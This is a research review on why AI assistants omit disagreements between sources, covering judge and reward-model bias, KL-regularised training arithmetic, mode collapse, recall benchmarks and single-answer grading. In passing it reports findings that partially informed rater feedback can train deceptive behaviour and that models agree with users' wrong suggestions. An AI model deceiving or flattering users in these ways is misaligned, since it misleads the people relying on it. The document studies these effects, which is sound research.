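When it compared two answers, the judge still preferred the direct one if both were correct. Given two correct answers that differed only in wording, it chose the direct one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four ties. The instructions allowed ties, and the judge declared one in 1,134 of 1,280 cases when both answers were wrong. But it almost never put confidence ahead of correctness. When it compared a hedged correct answer with a direct wrong one, it chose the correct answer 1,277 times.

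A developer could avoid this problem by having the judge grade each answer separately. Grading against a reference works for questions like these, which have short, known answers. It is harder to apply when sources disagree, because a reference answer of just "yes" would count against an accurate report of the dispute.

Newer or larger judges resisted bias better in JudgeBiasBench, a test of eleven judges and seven reward models (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Toward robust LLM-based judges*). The researchers took pairs of answers that people had compared and had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the worse answer more assertive and the better one less assertive. They made similar changes to length and other features. The table shows the share of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after each change.

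| Judge or reward model | Changed by assertiveness | Changed by length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for judging | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (reward model) | 6.3% | 15.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B (reward model) | 20.7% | 38.2% |

The low rate for Skywork-Llama-8B is surprising, because hedges lowered this reward model's accuracy by 27 points in the tests by Fein and colleagues. Those tests used very short answers, so the hedge made up much of the text. JudgeBiasBench uses ordinary requests and answers, where tone is only one of many differences between the answers. The penalty for a hedge in a one-line answer therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in a longer one. Pairs in JudgeBiasBench also had to pass a check by Gemini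 2.5 Pro, which may have removed the pairs with the most misleading wording.

An earlier Skywork reward model of the same size changed 21.6% of its correct verdicts in response to assertive wording. Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute the newer version's improvement to larger and cleaner preference data. They also reduced biases by training judges on pairs in which the worse answer had the misleading feature, while largely preserving the judges' general ability. Developers can evidently weaken the preference for confident wording in several ways, although none of the judges in these studies is a current frontier model.

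### Length as a counterweight

An answer that reports disagreement is usually longer than a one-sided one. For the fasting question, the one-sided answer has 14 words and the one that reports disagreement has 61. If reward models and AI judges score longer answers higher, the extra length could offset any penalty for doubt.

JudgeBiasBench offers some support for this. Length changed more verdicts than assertiveness did for 15 of the 18 judges and reward models. The longer answer was worse in these cases, so the preference wasn't simply for better content.

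Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models can be biased against long answers, whereas the older DeBERTa model favored them. They tested the models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. DeBERTa chose the correct answer over the wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was long. The four newer models did worse with the long version, and AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Its developers had curated its training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can go too far.

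The same AllenAI model often favoured longer answers in JudgeBiasBench, so the effect of length seems to depend on the task. Someone who asks for advice may want more explanation than someone who asks for a calculation. We can't tell from these results whether a reward model would treat the extra sentences in a disagreement report as useful content or as padding.

Correcting a reward model's length bias could remove either an advantage for long reports or a penalty against them, depending on the model. For DeBERTa, the probe correction for length reduced the success rate of long correct answers from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to the rate for concise ones. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it raised the rate for long answers to 75.5% but lowered accuracy on RewardBench2 by about two points.

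Even a strong preference for length wouldn't necessarily lead an assistant to report disagreements, because the assistant could get the same reward by giving more reasons for one side. In the DeepTRACE audit, even the longest reports were often one-sided.

Citations and specific details might also help reports score well, but stronger judges don't seem to be easily swayed by them. In JudgeBiasBench, adding citations or references to authorities to the worse answer changed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. Adding specific-sounding details changed 1.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 18.9% of AllenAI-Llama-8B's. One-sided answers can include citations and details, just as they can be long.

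### Do the results carry over to disagreement reports?

An answer that reports how sources disagree gives information that a hedge doesn't, so a reward model that rewards completeness might score it above a hedge, even if the model penalises hedges. Or the model might give it a lower score because it sounds like a hedge or lacks a simple yes or no. To find out, researchers would need to give a reward model both answers along with the conflicting passages.

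Fixes designed for hedged answers could increase the penalty on answers that report a disagreement between sources. PPO-M and PPO-C base their test of whether confidence is justified on what raters or the reward model prefer, not on what is true. Suppose an answer that gives only one view has a reward of 1.2, an answer that reports the disagreement has 0.8, and the running average is 1.0. If both state 90% confidence, PPO-C changes their rewards to 1.36 and 0.64, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.72. The second answer loses reward for stating high confidence, even though the assistant may have good reason to be confident that the sources disagree.

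The probe correction has a different weakness. It would probably raise the score of the vague reply that fasting "could possibly help", because it is mostly a hedge. It would raise the score of the reply that reports the disagreement only if the reward model represents such reports similarly to hedges. If it doesn't, the correction could rank the vague reply above the more useful one.

Researchers could instead build a probe for reports of disagreement, but wording alone doesn't show whether a reported disagreement is real. Fein and colleagues had a similar problem with sycophancy, because agreeing with a user is good only when the user is right. On one set of questions, their correction reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also reduced agreement with right suggestions, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to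 16.8%. Similarly, making a reward model more favourable to all reports of disagreement would raise the scores of invented disputes as well as real ones.

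## How can a slight preference for decisive answers remove disagreement from the output?

A small gap in reward can greatly change how an assistant answers. If 55% of raters choose a decisive answer and 45% choose one that reports the disagreement, training rewards the assistant for writing higher-scoring answers, not for matching that split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. An assistant that simply maximised reward would give the first answer every time.

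The penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this complete loss. It can still leave the less popular answer very rare.

### From a 55–45 split to 8%

The usual training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. For one question $x$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

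where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the starting model's probability for each answer $y$ and $\pi$ gives the trained assistant's. It is zero if training changes nothing.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. This means that if we take an answer's reward and subtract $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting one, the result must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

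$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. DPO aims at the same optimum.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the ratio between two answers, in which $Z(x)$ cancels out. For a disagreement report and a decisive answer whose reward is higher by $\Delta$, the ratio is

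$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{report})}{\pi^*(\text{decisive})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{report})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{decisive})} \times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose raters choose the decisive answer 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.20$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the model reports disagreement by $\exp(-\ln(55/45)/0.1) \approx 0.134$. If the model reported disagreement in 40% of its answers before training, those odds were 40 to 60, or about 0.667. Training reduces them to $0.667 \times 0.134 \approx 0.09$, so the model now reports disagreement in about 8% of its answers.

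Training goes this far and no further because the objective, reward minus penalty, is highest here. If a report has a reward of 0 and a decisive answer 0.20, the starting model scores 0.120. Cutting reports to 8% raises the average reward to 0.184, and subtracting a penalty of 0.026 leaves a total of 0.158. Removing reports altogether would lower the total to 0.150, because the penalty would grow more than the reward.

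The result depends heavily on the raters' split and $\beta$. The table shows how often an assistant would report disagreement after training if it did so 40% of the time before.

| Raters choosing the decisive answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 39% | 31% | 23% |
| 55% | 35% | 8% | 1% |
| 60% | 31% | 1% | 0.02% |

A $\beta$ of 0.1 is not extreme, since GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. At 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 would make the better-scoring answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as a lower-scoring answer that started out equally probable.

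The same arithmetic can favour answers that report disagreement. If 55% of raters chose them, training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would raise their share from 40% to 83%. If the starting model reported disagreement in only 5% of answers, the same training would raise the share to just 28%. For these answers to become the majority from a 5% start, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.07.

### What could weaken or strengthen the effect

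The calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, that all answers of the same kind get the same reward, and that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly. It also assumes that $\beta$ stays fixed and that training reaches the optimum.

Real training usually stops earlier. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping limits the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the assistant is still moving towards the same optimum. Developers also often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. This limits how much the assistant's answers can change overall, but reports may still disappear. Going from 40% reports to none takes a divergence of only about 0.51 on questions where sources conflict, and if few training questions are of this kind, the average divergence would barely change.

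Raters' preferences probably also vary between questions. Suppose 55% prefer the decisive answer on factual questions, and 55% prefer the answer that reports the disagreement on controversial ones. If the reward model learns this difference, the share of answers that report disagreement falls to 8% on factual questions and rises to 83% on controversial ones. Raters who seem indifferent on average could therefore produce an assistant that usually reports political disputes but rarely reports medical ones.

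Other conditions could strengthen the effect. A reward model may penalize answers that report disagreement more than raters do, as some reward models do with hedges. Some developers leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective preserves the lower-scoring answer. If the penalty is included but its weight, $\beta$, is small, an assistant that can't represent the ideal mix of answers can be pushed towards a very narrow set of them, according to the analysis in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

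The formula shows that a slight preference could be enough to remove disagreement from the output, but it doesn't show that this has happened. The key input, how often raters choose a decisive answer over an equally good disagreement report, is still unknown. If raters disliked these reports as much as they seem to dislike hedges in the counts by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, the gap would be about 0.18, and the rate would fall from 40% to 10%.

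Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the optimum match the reward model's preferences. With this penalty, the assistant in the worked example would report disagreement in 45% of its answers. When they tested a practical version on Llama 2 7B with $\beta$ at 1, their measure of the mismatch between the assistant and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Matching the raters would still not be ideal here, because a person who asks about fasting needs to hear about the warning every time, and the assistant would mention it in only a random 45% of replies.

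### When does reporting a conflict pay?

So far, the reward has depended only on the style of the answer. A better reward would also depend on whether the sources conflict. Let $p$ be the probability that they do, given what the assistant can tell from the pages. Let $m$ be the penalty for omitting a real conflict, $c$ the penalty for reporting a false one, and $h$ a flat penalty for reporting any conflict, real or false.

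An assistant that reports a conflict has an expected penalty of $h + (1-p)c$. An assistant that leaves it out has an expected penalty of $pm$. Reporting pays when the first is smaller, which gives

$$p > \frac{c + h}{c + m}$$

If omitting a real conflict and reporting a false one each carry a penalty of 1, and there is no flat penalty for reporting a conflict, the assistant should report any conflict that is more likely than not to be real. A flat penalty of 0.6 raises the required probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If the penalty for omitting a real conflict is 3 instead of 1, as it might be for a medical question, the required probability falls to 0.4 even with the flat penalty.

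Suppose each kind of error carries a penalty of 1 and reporting a conflict carries a flat penalty of 0.6. Reporting a conflict that is 70% likely to be real then has an expected score 0.2 lower than not reporting it. That is the same gap as the 55–45 split, so at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the assistant would report such conflicts about 8% of the time, down from 40%. Without the flat penalty, it would report them 97% of the time.

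When an assistant is almost certain that two passages contradict each other, a fixed penalty for reporting the disagreement matters only if it is at least as large as the penalty for leaving it out. The fixed penalty does more harm when the conflict is hard to confirm, such as when two studies may have measured different things.

Raters who never see the sources can't tell that an answer has left something out, so for them $m$ is zero. The threshold becomes $(c+h)/c$, which is never below 1, so the assistant never gains by reporting disagreement. Strictly, these raters can't recognise a false report either, so $c$ is also zero and only the flat penalty $h$ is left. If they like balanced answers, $h$ becomes negative, and the assistant gains by reporting disagreement whether or not the sources disagree.

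Showing the sources to only some of the raters may not be enough. If a share $s$ of them check the sources and the rest react only to style, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{c + h/s}{c + m}$$

Suppose raters who check the sources deduct 1 point for leaving out a real conflict or reporting a false one, and all raters deduct 0.6 points for any mention of a conflict. If 80% of raters check, mentioning a conflict improves the assistant's expected score only when the probability that the conflict is real is above 0.875. If half of them check, that threshold rises to 1.1, so the assistant scores better by leaving out even a conflict it is certain about.

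*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the more general problem of raters who see only part of what the assistant sees. It proves that their feedback can lead to deceptive behaviour, and reports small experiments in which modelling what raters could see improved the results. The analysis doesn't deal with conflicting sources, but a rater who reads only the answer also sees only part of what the assistant saw when it read nine pages.

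### Pooling raters who want different things

Raters also differ from one another, and an ordinary reward model combines all of their choices into one score per answer. Suppose that 60% of raters want a quick answer and choose the decisive one 80% of the time. The other 40% want to see disagreements and choose the report 70% of the time. Over all raters, the decisive answer wins

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60$$

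or 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is then about 0.41. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a starting rate of 40%, the assistant ends up reporting disagreement in about 1% of its answers. Users who resemble the second group would almost never get the kind of answer that group prefers, because the score doesn't depend on who is asking.

The majority's favourite doesn't always win when raters compare more than two kinds of answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that pooling such comparisons from raters who differ ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another.

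Suppose ten raters rank three answers: a decisive one, one that reports the disagreement and a vague hedge. Six raters rank them in that order. The other four put the report first, the hedge second and the decisive answer last. If an answer gets one point each time a rater ranks it above another, the decisive answer gets 12 points, the report 14 and the hedge 4. The report wins, even though six of the ten raters prefer the decisive answer to it.

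*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring a compromise that no group strongly opposes over an answer that a narrow majority prefers. Disagreement reports could benefit if people who want a quick answer still rank them second. If the six raters in the example ranked the hedge above the report, the decisive answer would win with 12 points, the hedge would get 10 and the report 8. The answers developers include in the comparisons, and how often they include them, can therefore determine whether disagreement reports remain in the output.

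### Evidence from mode collapse

Researchers have measured a related effect called mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same answer each time, although many others would be acceptable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar-sounding text. Apart from random noise, they model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

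where $q$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is how much raters favour text that a base model (one with no later training) finds likely. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, training makes common answers more common even when the alternatives are equally good.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters found the more typical text more helpful. However, some of the more typical answers may have been rated more helpful simply because they were clearer.

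A rough illustration treats reports as one text and decisive answers as another of equal quality. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and reports fall from 40% to about 6% even though no one dislikes them. This figure isn't a prediction, because the estimates come from average probabilities per token, not shares of answers. The starting rate matters, because the same bias would raise reports to 94% if they started at 60%.

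Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a model's poems differed in meaning at successive stages of training. They used Tülu 3 70B because its developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised training and 10.8% after preference training (DPO). Preference training roughly halved the remaining diversity, but most of the total drop happened during supervised training.

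*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives a broader comparison, covering 15 tasks and two versions of Olmo 3 7B: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table shows the average change in diversity at each post-training stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
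|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO had a much larger effect on Instruct, partly because Think had little diversity left to lose. Instruct's supervised training also began from the Think checkpoint, so the two versions aren't independent. Six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average, which suggests that the examples and rewards matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

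Losing diversity isn't always bad. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, only 38% of the diversity loss remained, so much of the rest came from removing errors. Supervised training doesn't always reduce diversity either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can bring diversity closer to the target, whether it starts too low or too high.

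These results support the idea that training can strongly favour some answers over others, but they measure how much answers differ from each other, not whether each answer reports the disagreement. An assistant that always gave both sides of the fasting question would have very low diversity, even though it was answering well. If it instead said "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, it would have more diversity, but each user would see only one side.

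A model that gives little variety between its answers may still be able to describe the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several poems with a probability for each, diversity stayed at about 30% even after DPO. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts requiring an even spread of options, models returned the same option in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the correct spread when asked. Reporting disagreement requires this ability to describe the spread, which may be why explicit instructions help so much on some conflict benchmarks.

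### Comparisons between checkpoints

A more direct test would be to run a benchmark such as NatConfQA on the same model before and after preference training. If raters favour decisive answers and training amplifies that preference, the model should report a smaller share of the conflicts after training. No published study appears to have done this, although a limited search could have missed one.

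The closest study is *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), which compares several training methods on the same starting model by testing whether the model follows a document that contradicts its memory. Results differed sharply between methods, and five variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, produced only small gains. But a model scores well on this test by adopting the document's answer, so a higher score doesn't mean it tells users about the conflict.

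*MetaFaith* (2025) measures how well the doubt in a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty. On this measure, Tülu 3 8B averaged 0.40 both before and after DPO. Some of the scores behind that average rose and others fell, including a drop from 0.45 to 0.28 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These figures don't show whether the model hedged less often after DPO. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did see less frequent hedging in a version of OpenAI's models trained with RLHF than in earlier ones.

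*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) shows that such comparisons are practical by testing agreement with the user at successive checkpoints of four open models. In all four, later training increased agreement with an opinion the user had stated. The sharpest rise came at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of stating an opinion grew from 19 to 42 points. A preference for agreeing with users could hide a conflict between sources when the user has already taken a side. However, recent frontier models resisted one form of pressure, adding "right?" to a question, while none of the open models did at any stage. So even if an open model reported disagreement clearly less often after DPO, the same might not be true of current commercial assistants.

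## What else produces single answers besides preference training?

An assistant could leave out disagreements even if raters liked hearing about them. It may have learned only one of the answers. It may have been given both but favoured the one that came first or that several pages repeated. Its developers may have trained it on questions that accept only one answer. None of these causes involves raters' preferences, so preference training can explain only the cases that these causes don't.

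### Answers missing from memory

An assistant that answers without searching can report only the disagreements it retained from training. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, published in August 2026, tests this by giving models no documents or search access and asking them the questions in ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 that each have two accepted answers. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27.

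The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would keep out of training data, because these pages contain more facts that few other pages report. Language models found pages that contradicted each other and wrote 8,254 candidate questions about the contradictions. An AI agent then searched for independent support for each answer, and human reviewers checked what it found. The questions that passed this review cover only 402 separate conflicts, so the results are less precise than the number of questions suggests.

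A reply shows complete recall if it contains both accepted answers and nothing incorrect. It shows partial recall if it contains only one of them, and failed recall if it contains neither or adds a wrong one. If $C$ and $P$ are the shares of complete and partial recall, conditional completeness is

$$K = \frac{C}{C + P}$$

This is how often a model that recalls something about the fact recalls both answers. The table shows some of the 32 models.

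| Model | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall | Conditional completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.2% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.1% | 50.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.6% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |

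Even the best model, Kimi K3, gave only one answer to 45.2% of the questions. Larger models failed outright much less often than small ones, but much of their improvement was partial recall. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both answers.

ElephantBench instructed each model that if it recalled "different reputable sources" giving different values, it should state all of them and note that sources disagree. This makes it less likely that the models knew both answers and kept one back, which would have made these scores a poor measure of memory. The benchmark therefore mainly measures what models can recall when told to report it, and it doesn't show how often they would mention a disagreement unprompted.

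The word "reputable" still made it reasonable for a model to leave out an answer it had learned. Some questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant* ask where Barack Obama was born and accept both Honolulu and Mombasa. A model that answers only Honolulu is right, and its training data probably included the false claim, but its reply counts as partial recall. Other questions make the task easier by hinting that sources conflict. One begins "According to various news reports". We can't tell how far these two flaws cancel out.

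The best evidence for a memory problem comes from how often each answer appears in training data. The researchers counted the pages supporting each answer in a public collection of web text, then estimated the effect of each count while holding the other fixed. When support for the rarer answer was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale), complete recall was 15.1 percentage points higher and partial recall was 15.4 points lower. When support for the more common answer was one standard deviation higher, partial recall was 14.2 points higher, failures were 10.2 points lower and complete recall was 4.0 points lower. Pages that give the common answer seem to help a model recall at least one answer, while pages that give the rarer one seem to help it recall both.

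This is a correlation, and the companies' own training data may differ from the public collection. Famous disputes also lead people to write pages that discuss both answers, which could teach a model about the dispute more effectively than separate pages do. When asked how many people the 1918 flu killed, 30 of the 32 models gave both estimates, 50 million and more than 100 million. None gave both reported prices of the Freedom 251, about $4 and $7.

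Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason why models get rare facts wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it only once can't reliably distinguish it from a plausible invention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their analysis predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An assistant that tries to recall a second date for an obscure event may therefore invent one, so leaving out the second date is sometimes safer.

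### What reasoning does to recall

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. On ElephantBench, doing so raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14.0 points. Reasoning doesn't change its weights, so the model must already have stored both answers to many of the questions where it gave only one without reasoning. Writing out its reasoning probably lets the model recall several values and compare them before it replies. A model that gives a single answer from memory may therefore still have stored the other one.

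The researchers report that reasoning had the opposite effect in the smallest Qwen3.5 models, lowering complete recall by 0.64 points for the 2B version and 0.37 points for the 4B version. Versions from 9B to 397B gained between 0.7 and 4.4 points. The losses amount to about seven and four questions out of 1,094. They could easily be chance, since changing only how randomly the model chose its words shifted complete recall by up to 0.46 points in four larger models.

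Two examples suggest how reasoning could still hurt. Without reasoning, the 2B model gave Frederick Douglass's birth year as 1818 and added that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it gave only 1818 and wrote that official records consistently confirm it. Without reasoning, the 4B model gave both August 5 and August 4 for Marilyn Monroe's death. With reasoning, it gave only August 5 and wrote that no reputable sources gave a different date. In both cases, the model seems to have treated one answer as established and dropped the other.

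In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* (2026), Fane and Surdeanu tested whether four models acknowledged disputes over 1,139 factual claims from Wikidata. The claims concern questions that have several legitimate answers depending on whose authority one accepts, such as which city is the capital of Israel. No model acknowledged the disputes reliably, and reasoning hurt more than it helped.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the gains on ElephantBench. Reasoning may help a model recall a second answer and also make it more likely to settle on one. Better recall matters most when the second answer is obscure and the prompt asks for it. If a model can already recall a dispute without reasoning, further recall adds little, and reasoning may only make the model more likely to favor one side.

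Missing memory is a much weaker explanation when an assistant can search. All the pages in CONFLICTS and NatConfQA were in the model's input, so the disagreement didn't have to be stored in its memory. Memory could still affect how much weight the model gives each page.

### Repetition, order and prior belief

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studied how models choose an answer from conflicting documents. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" Each question comes with an average of nine paragraphs from Google results, split almost evenly between yes and no. A model first answered without the documents, to establish its prior belief, and then with them.

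In one test, Naphade gave each model up to ten paragraphs that all opposed its first answer. The paragraphs were either distinct or rewordings of a single one. The table shows how often each model changed its answer, along with the results for the ordinary mixed sets.

| Model | Mixed set | Different opposing paragraphs | Rewordings of one opposing paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
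| Gemini 2.5 | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When the evidence was mixed, the models usually kept their first answer. That is often reasonable, since an even split gives little reason to change it. But they also kept it on about a third of the questions when every paragraph opposed it and no paragraph repeated another. Even that isn't always a mistake, since a model should keep saying that vaccines don't cause autism however many pages disagree.

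Documents shifted the answers of larger models less. In Naphade's fitted trend across ten Llama and Qwen models, documents shift the probability of "yes" by about 0.18 in a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 0.12 in one with 70 billion. Size explains less than half of the variation between models. Naphade gives a much smaller shift of 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B, but that figure matches the change in the model's average answer, in which shifts towards "yes" and towards "no" cancel out.

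In all four models, rewordings of one paragraph changed more answers than different paragraphs did. Different paragraphs should have changed more, since rewordings add no evidence. But on questions where the answer did change, it took an average of only 1.3 to 1.5 different paragraphs, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of repetition. GroupQA averages fewer than five paragraphs on each side of a question, while a language model can produce unlimited rewordings, so the models may have seen more rewordings than different paragraphs. The rewordings may also have been clearer than raw web text. Each comparison used a sample of 200 questions, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

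Repetition also mattered less when the model had already seen both sides. When Naphade gave the models one supporting and one opposing paragraph before adding more evidence, they needed more of it to change their answers, and the effect of extra rewordings fell quickly. For Llama, different paragraphs now had more influence than rewordings, though rewordings sometimes remained stronger in the smaller models. An assistant that finds a real conflict has also seen both sides, so copied pages may sway a large model less than the table suggests.

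The order of the paragraphs had a small effect. With one paragraph on each side, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its first answer when the paragraph supporting it came first. Kurfali and Östling instead found a preference for later statements.

GroupQA's biggest limitation for explaining one-sided answers is that it required models to answer yes or no, or to give a probability for each, so they couldn't report that the paragraphs disagreed. When asked separately which answer each paragraph supported, they recognised the conflict about 90% of the time and labelled about 76% of the paragraphs correctly. Repetition, order and prior belief can therefore influence a forced choice even when a model can recognise the disagreement. These tests are much better at explaining which answer an assistant picks than why it doesn't mention the other.

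An assistant's explanation of why it believed one source over another may also be unreliable. Naphade asked Llama which paragraph would change its answer most if removed, then tested this by removing each in turn. Llama named the right one on 26% of 200 questions. Asking models to reason step by step barely changed their answers, but the request came after they had already chosen a side in their first reply.

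### Grading against one correct answer

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, blame much of models' overconfidence on the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being correct, even 5%.

Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge. When uncertain, model A answers "I don't know" and model B guesses. B scores higher on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants to rank high on a leaderboard has a reason to build B. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked give no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than an answer with invented details.

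Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ on average by guessing, so it should say that it doesn't know.

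This argument is about a model's doubt in its own answer, but single-answer tests score responses to conflicting sources in a similar way. Suppose one page says April 4, another says May 30, and the model thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer key has April 4. Answering "April 4" scores 0.6 on average, while listing both dates without choosing scores zero under a strict grader. "It was probably April 4, though one site has May 30" might also average 0.6, if the grader accepts any reply that commits to the right date. On a multiple-choice test, the model can't add that another site disagrees.

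Single-answer grading therefore penalises an assistant for not choosing. It doesn't have to penalise one that chooses and then mentions the other side, but it doesn't reward the mention. A confidence threshold wouldn't reward the mention either. It could make "I don't know" a better answer to the fasting question than a wild guess, but the person with diabetes still wouldn't hear about the warning.

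Tests affect a model indirectly, through what developers decide to improve. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same scoring during training. Software checks each answer against a known correct one and rewards a match. Developers use RLVR to improve mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

To see why this pushes a model towards its likeliest answer, take 100 questions on which the model gives one answer a 60% chance of matching the key and another answer 40%, and suppose those estimates are accurate. If it answers in those proportions, it expects to match

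$$100 \times (0.6^2 + 0.4^2) = 52$$

of the keys. If it always gives the likelier answer, it expects to match 60. Training rewards the second policy, even though the other answer is right in 40 of the 100 cases.

The expected rewards of the two answers differ by 0.2, the same gap as in the earlier example where raters split 55–45. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, training would again cut the less likely answer's share from 40% to about 8%, although here no rater expressed a preference. The calculation applies to questions whose answers the model can't learn individually. If it sees the same question often enough in training, it can learn which answer the key accepts.

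Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can narrow a model's answers even when the checker accepts several. At the ideal optimum, two answers with equal rewards would keep their original ratio, but training can reward only answers the model produces. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time and another 5%. In eight attempts, the first has a 99.6% chance of appearing at least once and the second a 34% chance. When only the first appears, training makes it more common, which leaves less probability for the second.

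*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, training is more likely to reinforce correct answers that were already likely, and also gives them larger boosts. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) describe the result as a self-reinforcing collapse onto a narrow subset of correct answers. Their added penalty for spreading probability unevenly among correct answers increased the variety of equations in correct solutions by up to 45%, with little change in first-attempt accuracy.

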